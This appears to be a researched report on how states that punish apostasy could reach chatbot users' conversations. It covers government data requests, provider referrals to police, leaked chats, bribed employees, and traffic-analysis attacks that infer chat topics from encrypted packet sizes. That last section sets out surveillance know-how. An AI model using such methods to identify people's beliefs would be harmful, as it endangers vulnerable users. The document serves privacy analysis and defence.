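OpenAI received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to two of its publications, one of them *Trust & transparency*. Requests for non-content data grew faster. The table covers four half-year periods, with figures from those two publications and OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

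| Period | Content requests | Content requests that led to disclosure | Accounts affected by those disclosures | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 84 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | Not in the headline figures | Not in the headline figures | 620 | 28 |

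In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of non-content requests. It answered only one of the ten emergency requests, which suggests it does not simply accept police claims of urgency.

Anthropic reports much smaller numbers, with no content, non-content or emergency requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also reported 20 non-content requests, and disclosed data in response to seven of them, along with seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. The report for the second half of 2025 was still the latest on the company's transparency page in July 2026.

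These totals are tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users. Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests for consumer data across all its services in the second half of 2025. Requests for chatbot data will probably keep rising as more police forces learn what the logs contain. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski.

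Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic breaks its figures down by country or by alleged offence, so all 146 content requests could have come from US police, or some could have come from Pakistan. The figures do not show whether a state that punishes apostasy has ever requested a user's data from either company, or received any. Google has long published totals by country, but they combine its services, so a request about a Gemini conversation cannot be distinguished from one about Gmail. Google counts requests that arrive through diplomatic channels separately, and its *Transparency Report* recorded 2,667 of them in one reporting period.

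Providers could easily publish a breakdown of government requests by country, which would let readers see whether Saudi Arabia or Pakistan had begun to ask for chats. It would not reveal relabelled charges, because a blasphemy case that police had filed as cybercrime would appear only as one request from Pakistan. Providers would also have to publish the alleged offences, and perhaps the number of requests they refused on human-rights grounds.

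### What Pakistan asked of Facebook in 2017

In March 2017, Pakistan's interior minister, Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, said the government had asked Facebook to help identify people accused of posting blasphemous material about Islam, including Pakistanis living abroad. He said officials had identified 11 people for questioning and would seek to extradite any who were outside the country.

Facebook answered that it disclosed account information only under its terms and applicable law, and that foreign governments might need to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. It did not publicly rule out helping in blasphemy cases, although its answer looked like a polite refusal because Pakistan and the United States had no such treaty. Facebook's vice-president for public policy met the minister in Islamabad that July. Pakistani media reported that the company rejected a separate government proposal to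 link every account to a mobile phone number.

It is unclear whether Facebook identified anyone. Its transparency reports from the period show that it gave Pakistan at least some data for more than half of the country's requests, but they do not list the crimes police were investigating, which could have included kidnapping, fraud or blasphemy.

In June 2017 an anti-terrorism court in the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur sentenced Taimoor Raza to death for insulting Muhammad on Facebook. A request for his data could therefore have named a terrorism court even though it concerned only what he had said about religion.

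Pakistan could also pressure a company with no office there by blocking its service. It had blocked Facebook for nearly two weeks in 2010 over a contest to draw Muhammad, and YouTube from 2012 to 2016 over a film that mocked him. A chatbot provider could face the same threat, and it might hand over one user's login records rather than lose millions of users, particularly if the government described that user as a terrorist in its order.

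The comparison with Facebook is limited because Pakistan was mainly pursuing public posts, which officials could read before they contacted the company. A chatbot conversation is private, so police would usually need a suspect, a screenshot or an informer before they knew there was anything to request.

### When the provider has something to lose in the country

A government can more easily obtain the logs if the provider has a local office, data centre or business partner, because it can act against people and property within its reach. Police can threaten an employee with arrest, and a regulator can fine the company or withdraw its licence. Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, says it responds to valid legal requests from countries where it is located, after reviewing them against local law and its own standards. Yahoo's operation in China gave police data that helped convict the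 journalist Shi Tao.

AI companies are building closer ties with Gulf governments. In November 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers store their data in the United Arab Emirates, which still punishes blasphemy. OpenAI is also a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi led by G42, whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser. Google opened a cloud region in the Saudi city of Dammam in 2023, despite objections from human rights groups. In November 2025 xAI announced a Saudi data centre with HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company, and the partners said they would deploy Grok across the kingdom.

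None of this shows that ordinary users' chats are stored in the Gulf. OpenAI's storage option is for organisations and developers, and a data centre can run a model without keeping the conversations. A government's access depends on who holds the logs and the keys needed to read them. A local partner that only supplies buildings and power may have no access to the text, but one that operates the chatbot under licence has the same records that OpenAI or xAI would otherwise have.

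US authorities can also reach data that a US provider stores locally, because the CLOUD Act requires the provider to answer a valid US warrant wherever it keeps the data. A conversation stored in Abu Dhabi would therefore be exposed to two governments. The provider could face a local order to disclose it and a US prohibition on doing so, a conflict that Congress acknowledged when it passed the Act. An executive in California might obey the US prohibition, but a local manager might disclose the conversation if police had taken their passport.

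The arrangement is riskier still for people who use a chatbot through an employer or university. When police ask for data from a business account, Anthropic generally tells them to contact its customer first, and Google notifies the account's administrator. This gives an organisation in the United States a chance to contest the request. In Saudi Arabia, it could send police to a public university whose administrators may be able to export a student's chats and have little power to refuse, so the student might get almost none of the protection that US law offers, even when using an American chatbot.

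### Domestic chatbots

HUMAIN released its Arabic chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, in Saudi Arabia in August 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the company, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. HUMAIN says it runs the chatbot on infrastructure inside the kingdom and complies with the Saudi data-protection law. That law lets companies disclose personal data to public bodies for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements.

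A Saudi prosecutor who wants a HUMAIN Chat user's conversations therefore needs neither a treaty nor a foreign judge's approval. The Stored Communications Act does not apply, and nobody outside the kingdom would check whether apostasy is a crime elsewhere. No public evidence shows that HUMAIN has given the authorities a conversation about religion, though a closed trial in Riyadh might never reveal how investigators found the defendant.

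For a foreign government seeking chat logs, DeepSeek, which stores its users' chats in China, falls between a US provider and a domestic one. A 2018 Chinese law forbids companies in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the Chinese government's approval. A Pakistani prosecutor would need that approval, and Chinese officials might care more about relations with Pakistan than about a Pakistani user's religious freedom.

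## Could the provider itself report the user to police?

Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI both report some users without waiting for a request. The publicly reported cases involve alleged threats of violence or sexual images of children, never religion. But in autumn 2026, alerts about three Claude users reached a Pakistani agency that also investigates blasphemy, and its officers seized devices from at least two of those users. Someone who has told a chatbot they no longer believe could come to police attention because of something else they typed.

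### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems scan what users write for possible rule violations. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI may ban the user. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a date.

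Context helps the reviewer distinguish a threat from passing anger, but a reviewer checking one angry sentence about a user's father may also read weeks of the user's questions about leaving Islam.

In September 2026, a Florida woman who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a diary wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Claude's safety systems flagged the entry, and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. She is charged under a state law that covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* suggests that a chatbot conversation may meet that condition. If a court agrees because company staff might read the chat, a prosecutor in a country that punishes only public insults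 to religion could similarly argue that a chatbot conversation is public.

Anthropic's published threshold for disclosure is lower than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy of 10 September 2026 allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent, and damage to a building could be enough. For emergency requests from police, Anthropic's report on those requests gives a stricter test, danger of death or serious physical injury. That report does not count the cases Anthropic refers to police on its own initiative, as Tom's Hardware points out.

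OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI did not say which countries received them or how many led to charges. A year earlier, it was making about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. If the two figures measure the same thing, OpenAI now makes at least six times as many referrals in three months as it used to make in a year.

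Anthropic has published no such figure. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. Those bans covered every kind of violation, so the reversals don't show how often reviewers misjudge threats. Some users did get wrong decisions corrected by appealing, but users can't appeal a police report they don't know about.

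Anthropic does count its reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation. In those six months it sent 15,079 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that passes such reports to police around the world. The center says 77 percent of the reports it received in 2025 involved users outside the United States, according to Arab News. For this kind of crime, then, a US intermediary already routinely passes foreign users' details to their local police.

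### Anthropic's law-enforcement clause before and after 8 July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the clause on disclosure to authorities in its July 2026 privacy policy, and commentators disagree about whether the new wording gives the company more discretion. The table compares the January and July wording, which ConductAtlas reproduces side by side.

| | Policy effective 12 January 2026 | Policy effective 8 July 2026 |
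|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "Governmental regulatory authorities" and third parties | Government authorities, law enforcement and other third parties |
| Test for safety disclosures | "If we determine" that disclosure is necessary | Good-faith belief, based on the available information, that disclosure is reasonably necessary |
| Harm covered | Threats to the health and safety of the user or anyone else | Serious harm to any person or to property |
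| Crime covered | Fraud; assisting government investigations | Fraud "or other illegal activity" |
| Other grounds | Legal claims, contracts, and anything else the law permits or requires | Legal compliance, enforcing terms, and protecting rights, property, security or safety |

AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Privacy Policy Update Removes a Key User Protection* argues that Anthropic used to protect data unless a court or legal process required disclosure, and now protects it unless the company decides otherwise. That misdescribes the old policy, since the version Anthropic published in February 2025 already contained the "if we determine" wording. In September 2026, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television also complained that the revisions let Anthropic share data with US intelligence agencies without legal procedures, according to The Straits Times' *China state TV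 affiliate flags Anthropic data and privacy risks*.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026) rated the whole July update low in severity and neutral in direction. Anthropic says it "added clarity" about when it may share data with third parties.

The old text was broad enough to cover reporting a suspected poisoning, so the new clause probably gave Anthropic no new power. The new wording is narrower in some ways, because it requires a good-faith belief and drops the old permission to disclose whatever the law allowed.

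The phrase "other illegal activity" is troubling for a person leaving Islam because the clause does not say which country's law applies, and apostasy is illegal in Brunei. Nothing suggests that Anthropic interprets the clause to cover apostasy. The Stored Communications Act should still keep the text of a chat from police in Brunei, though it gives much less protection to the user's name and phone number. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that the clause excludes conduct protected by international human rights law.

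### Three Claude users in Pakistan

The first Pakistani case became public in September 2026. Anthropic alerted the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about a Claude user, according to Geo News' *Chatbot that called FBI* (2026). The FBI then sent Pakistan a "Threat to Life" notification, which the foreign ministry forwarded to the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), according to a police report seen by Arab News. The notification described research into lethal substances over several sessions.

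The alert suggested that the user might be in Faisalabad. An NCCIA official told Arab News that investigators had to use internet addresses and the national identity database to find the user, a 17-year-old student in another city, Bahawalpur. They obtained a warrant, raided his home and took his phone and several chemicals, including methanol. According to the police report, the Claude app was on the phone and the email account linked to it was active.

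Investigators allege that he had put methanol in his father's food and was planning a second attempt with a plant poison. The police report includes several messages he allegedly sent. In one he wrote that his father had "accidentally" swallowed methanol and that nothing had happened. In another he asked how long the plant poison would take to act. Police registered the report after the raid, so it is unclear whether they got the messages from the FBI or from the phone.

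The teenager denied the allegations. Police registered a case against him for attempted murder and an electronic-crime offence, and Geo News reports that a court granted him bail after his father forgave him. According to Arab News, the NCCIA named him in its first public statement without giving his age, and said it had saved a life but not whose. Being publicly named in this way could by itself endanger a person accused of apostasy.

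The second user was a 17-year-old in Karachi. Geo News reports that Claude flagged his conversation between 1 and 4 September, after he described a plan to kill the son of a police officer who had insulted his father. When the NCCIA traced him, he said he had been researching a story. Officers also questioned his father. The agency could not prosecute the boy because it had established nothing against him, but it kept him under watch.

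An NCCIA official in Karachi gave Arab News a somewhat different account, saying officers were still searching for the teenager and did not know whom he wanted to kill. In both accounts, there was no case to bring. Even so, the police now watch a teenager who had committed no proven offence, and his father learned about the conversation. For a user hiding a loss of faith, a police visit to their father might do the most damage.

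In November the NCCIA arrested a 17-year-old student in Lahore. The agency said he had threatened through an AI platform to bomb a college and set it on fire, according to Arab News. The platform had closed his account for violating its violence policy and passed the information on through an international channel. The NCCIA traced the account's internet address to Lahore and found no explosives or weapons in the raid.

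The agency's statement did not name the platform. According to Rediff, Atif Ameer, an NCCIA official in Lahore, identified it as Claude and said the information had come from the FBI and "Claude AI". He said the student had asked how to mix chemicals into an explosive. Officers took a laptop containing data from the conversations and sent his phone for forensic examination. They had not established whether he had a grudge against the college or had done anything beyond typing the messages. According to IANS's *17-year-old arrested in Lahore after Claude AI chat reveals blast plans* (2026), investigators were also examining his wider online activity and possible contacts.

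US law may explain why the alerts went through the FBI, since the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only US agencies. The Act restricts providers, so it doesn't stop the FBI from passing the material on. A provider report therefore lets Pakistani police get the material without the US warrant they would otherwise need, although a judge would probably have approved one in a case of real attempted murder.

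In a similar case in South Korea, a man in his forties who was angry at Claude's answers threatened on 24 November 2026 to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and personal information to the FBI, and Korean police traced his internet address and searched his home on 2 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI, Prompting Police Visit* (2026). The police found nothing dangerous and did not formally book him, but were still considering charges. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it referred him, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

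### How a report about violence could expose a loss of faith

The NCCIA also pursues religious offences. In July 2026 it held the YouTuber Rehan Tariq for six days over a podcast in which he and a religious scholar discussed sectarian issues. The charges included outraging religious feelings under section 295-A of the penal code, one of Pakistan's blasphemy offences, and wounding religious feelings under section 298, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *YouTuber Rehan Tariq arrested over controversial podcast* (2026). A magistrate then sent him to jail while the case continued.

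Tariq's podcast was public, and there is no sign that an AI company reported him. His case shows only that the agency examining a teenager's phone for evidence of a bomb plot can also open a blasphemy case. If its officers found a conversation in which the teenager rejected Muhammad's prophethood, they would not have to refer it to anyone else.

The Pakistani cases show that a provider's report can lead police to seize a phone. None of the published accounts mentions officers finding religious material on the phone or charging someone over it. That they could do so is an inference, but a fairly small one, because Iranian investigators have searched phones for evidence of belief and Pakistan's section 295-C does not require an insult to be public.

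Neither company lists questions about apostasy as a reason to report a user to police, and OpenAI still makes few referrals for a service of its size. But people who leave a religion against their family's wishes may have more reason than most to write about violence, because some of them live with it.

Anger is the most obvious trigger for a report. A young man whose brother has beaten him for missing prayers might type that he is going to kill his brother and that there is a knife in the kitchen. A reviewer who reads the rest of the conversation may recognise despair. But under OpenAI's flexible criteria, the reviewer could refer the young man to police without evidence of a definite plan, and officers would then arrive at the house where the brother lives.

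OpenAI said in 2025 that it does not refer cases of self-harm to police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Mint's *Think twice before typing!*. Anthropic's clause has no such exclusion and refers to serious harm to "any person", which on its face includes the user. But the publicly reported cases at Anthropic all involved threats to other people, so the clause may be broader than the company's practice.

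A message can suggest a danger to both the user and someone else. A Brazilian farmer spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his young son and himself, and considered attacking police so that they would shoot him, according to vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary of a BBC report. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. A convert who wrote that she wanted to kill herself and her abusive husband would probably lose the protection OpenAI gives to messages about suicide alone.

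OpenAI may also alert a parent by email, text message or push notification if a teenager's account is linked to the parent's and the company's systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI says it shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. Even a notice that doesn't mention religion could lead a parent to take the phone and ask what is wrong.

A disclosure meant to protect a user could also reveal to local police that she has left her religion. If a woman in Lahore wrote that her uncle had promised to kill her for leaving Islam, Anthropic's clause would allow a disclosure to save her life, and the FBI might send Pakistan a notification like the one about the poisoning. Local officers would then learn of both the threat and the reason for it. No such case is publicly known, and a careful reviewer might see the problem, but neither company's published threshold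 requires reviewers to look for it.

### The case for reporting

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities in Canada, but the leaders decided against it and closed the account. The user opened another account. In February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother, then shot dead five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

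OpenAI said it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold then required. Later that month, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account if it discovered it today. Sam Altman apologised for the failure to alert police. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits, and British Columbia has also sued.

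Nobody can know whether a call to police would have prevented the shooting, but officers could have visited the user, spoken to her family and looked for weapons. OpenAI could do none of this by closing her account. Similarly, in the Bahawalpur case, the teenager reportedly turned to Grok and ChatGPT after Claude refused to help, according to Geo News. Only Anthropic alerted the FBI. If the allegations are true, the teenager's father was still in danger after the refusal, and Anthropic's report may have saved the father's life.

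Reporting could also save people who leave their religion. A man planning to kill his sister because she has become a Christian might ask a chatbot how to make her death look like an accident. A rule against ever reporting users in Pakistan would protect him along with the people who only want to discuss their doubts.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a legal duty to report serious online threats. It accepts that a police visit can frighten people and escalate into serious harm, and proposes that experts screen the content first. It also concedes that a duty might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly credible and imminent. A strict duty could also harm at-risk users by taking away the provider's freedom to consider what the country receiving the report might do to them.

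According to Mint, OpenAI noted that too much reporting could also do harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Mint also describes a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI chose not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the newspaper knew of no violence he had committed since. He might have needed help more than an arrest, although few parents at his school would have wanted OpenAI to take that risk.

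The argument for reporting is strongest where police can be trusted to deal with the threat and ignore anything else in the report. The Canadian government, for example, was asking for information about a possible killer. In a country with blasphemy laws, a report to police can save one person's life but endanger someone else's, and the reviewer in San Francisco may not recognize that danger.

### Possible safeguards

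A provider could check which country is likely to receive a report before sending it. OpenAI's human-rights condition covers only data that governments request, but a provider could apply a similar check to its own reports. It could send any case from a country that punishes apostasy or blasphemy to a senior reviewer, who would look for religious material as well as violence.

The check should not automatically stop the report. In Bahawalpur the messages described a victim, a poison and an apparent first attempt, and the father might have died if nobody had reported them. Geo News's account of the Karachi chat also describes a victim and a method, so that teenager might have come to the NCCIA's attention even under a stricter threshold. But a stricter threshold could exclude the young man who writes one angry sentence about his brother.

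A fair objection to setting a higher threshold in such countries is that people in Karachi would get less protection from murder than people in Vancouver. The provider may also be wrong about the country. Someone in Iran who uses ChatGPT through a Dutch VPN server may appear to be in the Netherlands.

Disclosing only the relevant messages would keep the provider from sending police a record of someone's disbelief. A report about a poisoning doesn't need the user's views on the Qur'an. But selecting messages can mislead. According to Rijo, the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's words without ChatGPT's replies, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot encouraged him. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. A provider could do better by including the replies to the threatening messages, removing unrelated passages about religion and telling police that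 it had removed something. It would keep the full text for a court that could hear both sides.

Even a perfect extract protects the user only until officers seize the phone. Before passing an alert to another country, the FBI could attach conditions, for example that police use the information only to prevent the harm named in the alert and destroy what they have copied if they find no crime. Pakistan could ignore such conditions, and the FBI might never find out. But Pakistan's foreign ministry has publicly welcomed the alerts, so the risk of losing them might give Pakistan some reason to comply. The FBI could also ask for an assurance that police will not bring religious charges based on devices they seize in these cases.

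Direct channels between providers and foreign police would make such conditions harder to impose. O'Leary promised Canada a direct point of contact at OpenAI so that reports would arrive quickly. Sending reports through the FBI is slower, but it gives an American official a chance to withhold or edit a report bound for a country where apostasy or blasphemy can carry the death penalty.

Providers could also publish how many reports they make and where the information goes. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to breaking the figures down by country. Anthropic could add the same figures to its existing reports. Both companies' figures should include cases in which police found nothing, because counting the Karachi teenager and the Bahawalpur poisoning suspect as equal successes would hide the harm done by mistaken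 reports.

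## Can conversations leak without any request or report?

Chatbot conversations have reached strangers through share buttons and unprotected databases. Employees can also leak data, as when a Twitter employee sold user data to a Saudi official. Someone monitoring network traffic may be able to guess a conversation's topic without reading it. No publicly known apostasy case began in any of these ways. But they all bypass the provider's lawyers and the US courts, and some could help a state find people it does not yet suspect.

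### Conversations that users published by accident

When a user shares a chat, the provider puts a copy on a web page that anyone with the link can open. The user may think of the link as a private message to one friend, but search engines can list the page if the provider allows it.

ChatGPT's sharing window used to include a box marked "Make this chat discoverable". Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that many users misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, and cites a count of almost 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. Some discussed the user's mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option around the start of August 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short experiment meant to help people find useful conversations and admitted that it had made accidental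 sharing too easy.

Google was also listing shared Grok conversations, even though Elon Musk used the episode to promote Grok. Grok's share button did not warn users that a chat could become public, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's AI app posted shared chats to a public feed called Discover. Many users did not realise this, and the chats often contained highly personal information. Google had already stopped its search engine from listing chats with Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Meta was still letting search engines list shared chats in August 2025.

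If a woman had asked ChatGPT how to tell her sister that she no longer believed, she might well have sent her sister a link to the conversation. Even without her name, the family details on the page could have identified her. While Google listed such pages, an official could have searched them for a phrase such as "I left Islam" without a suspect or a warrant. The search would probably have found very few people, because 4,500 conversations are a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT's users write. Removing a page from the search results does not delete copies that someone has already saved.

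### Exposed databases

In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could take full control of it. Fortune (2025) reported that the database had no password and that Wiz's researchers found it within minutes of starting to look. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. It is unclear whether anyone malicious had found it first.

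A much larger leak in early 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An independent researcher said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The files contained each user's whole chat history and the model they had chosen. The leak also exposed data from other apps by the same developer, Codeway.

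An AI chat app leaked users' conversations because of a mistake in how it used Google Firebase, a service that stores data for mobile apps, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Users had asked the app how to kill themselves and how to make methamphetamine, so they evidently thought their conversations were private.

An app like this creates another copy of the conversation that the model provider's promises do not cover. Someone might choose Claude inside Chat & Ask AI because Anthropic deletes chats within 30 days, but Codeway kept the full history in its own database. The risk may be greatest in countries such as Iran, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots and a third-party app may be easier to get.

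A state that obtained such a database could search it for "apostasy" in several languages and read the matching conversations in full. It would still have to link the accounts to people, and would find only those who used that app. Criminals could also search the database for people to blackmail, and a user hiding a conversion would have more reason than most to pay.

### A bribed employee

Saudi Arabia has obtained user data from inside an American technology company. Between November 2014 and May 2015, Saudi officials and an intermediary persuaded two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to look up critics of the government, according to the complaint described in the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. The data included email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and dates of birth. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia the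 day after Twitter confronted him and, prosecutors allege, soon began working for the kingdom.

More than 6,000 accounts were affected, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. They included at least 30 that Saudi police had also asked Twitter about through emergency requests. A government can therefore seek the same person's data through both official requests and a bribed employee, so refusing an emergency request may not keep the data from the government.

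Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. A Saudi official gave him a watch that he later valued at $42,000 and sent two payments of $100,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying records.

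The case is not over. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying a document, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Prosecutors had tried him in California over a fake invoice he made at home in Seattle. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, and the Court returned the case to the Ninth Circuit (US Supreme Court, *Abouammo v. United States*, 2026).

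Such data can seriously harm a user. In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced the aid worker Abdulrahman al-Sadhan to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical Twitter account, according to The New Republic's *Twitter Is Enabling Saudi Arabia’s Brutal Crackdown on Dissent*. It is unclear whether data from the two employees helped officials identify him.

The Saudi officials could read the critics' posts and needed the employees only to find out who had written them. Chatbot conversations aren't public, so an official would have to give a bribed employee a name, an email address or a phone number to look up. The employee could then take the conversations too, if their job gave them access. Reviewers at several AI companies have some access, though Anthropic says it logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation stored from its most capable models. Logging makes an employee who steals conversations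 easier to catch, but it may not stop one who is about to leave the country.

### What an observer sees of an encrypted chat

An internet provider can see when a customer uses a chatbot and how much data goes in each direction. Encryption hides the words but does not fully hide their length, because the encryption chatbots commonly use makes each encrypted message as long as the original text plus a fixed amount.

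Chatbots send an answer while they are still writing it, and many services have sent each token, a word or part of a word, separately. If an answer begins "You can leave", an observer might see three messages whose sizes correspond to words of three, three and five letters. Software can learn which patterns of message sizes and pauses go with which subjects. In 2024 Roy Weiss and two colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of a chatbot's responses and to infer the topic of 53 percent, according to a summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

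Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) then tested, in *Whisper Leak*, whether an observer could pick out a single sensitive subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 models 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the detection software had to recognise the subject in wording it had not been trained on.

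The researchers scored the software on a scale where 100 percent means it found every target conversation and raised no false alarms. It scored above 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models, including several from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. It scored 91 percent on Claude 3 Haiku and 82 to 84 percent on the Gemini models. Anthropic and Google were already sending several tokens at a time, which obscures the pattern.

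In Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the software would do if only 1 conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, it could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. The paper concludes that a government or internet company could reliably identify people asking about a forbidden subject, but cautions that the projections are based on limited test data.

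McDonald and Bar Or began warning companies in June 2025, and several changed their systems before the study came out:

| Company | Date of the fix |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to the data they send to disguise the length of each token. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the software's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, although McDonald and Bar Or judge that the remaining risk is probably no longer a practical one. Some companies declined to make changes and others never answered.

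In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. Their software identified the topic of medical and legal conversations about 90 percent of the time. They point out that most apps built on another company's model cannot add this padding themselves, so their users may be more exposed on the network as well as in the app's database.

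*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which software sorted encrypted replies into six categories, such as code and mathematics. The software was right 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Every conversation in the test belonged to one of the six categories, which a real observer could not assume. Telling code from a summary is also much easier than telling a doubter from a believer.

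### How many people the software would wrongly flag

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when used to find something rare. Suppose a state monitors 1 million conversations, each by a different person, and 1 in 10,000, or 100 in total, concerns leaving Islam. Nobody has measured the real proportion. Suppose the software detects half of those 100. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on its false-positive rate, the share of the other 999,900 conversations that it incorrectly flags.

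| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

Software that flags one innocent conversation in a thousand would still be wrong about 95 percent of the people it flagged. At that rate, someone who had 1,000 unrelated conversations in a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

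The perfect precision projected in *Whisper Leak* is weaker evidence than it looks. For several models, the projection falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the software must catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce exactly that drop. So "no false alarms" seems to mean none in about 2,300, and a test of that size cannot rule out an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.13 percent. At that rate, the software would wrongly flag about 1,300 people in the example above.

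The errors would probably be worse in practice, because the unrelated questions from Quora covered topics such as rainbows and coding courses, whereas other conversations in Saudi Arabia or Pakistan would include homework on Islamic law and questions about prayer. A student asking why classical jurists prescribed death for apostates might get an answer much like the one given to a person thinking of leaving, and an eavesdropper could not tell from packet sizes which of the two had asked. The study also used English questions and single exchanges, so its figures may not apply to long conversations in Arabic or Urdu.

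A state could still use software like this as a first filter. McDonald and Bar Or note that several suspicious conversations from one user would raise an observer's confidence. Police might ignore a single flag but look harder at a subscriber with ten, especially one who also visits Christian websites. That would remove many random errors, but it would not protect the law student, whose homework could be flagged every week. A state that doesn't mind frightening innocent people could also send police to visit everyone the software flags.

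*Detecting Shadow AI* lists other difficulties with this kind of monitoring, including the need for equipment on the right part of the network and separate training for each provider. It adds that the traffic does not reveal which user produced it. A national internet company can narrow this down because it knows which customer has the connection, although a whole family may share it.

### Which routes suit which kind of search

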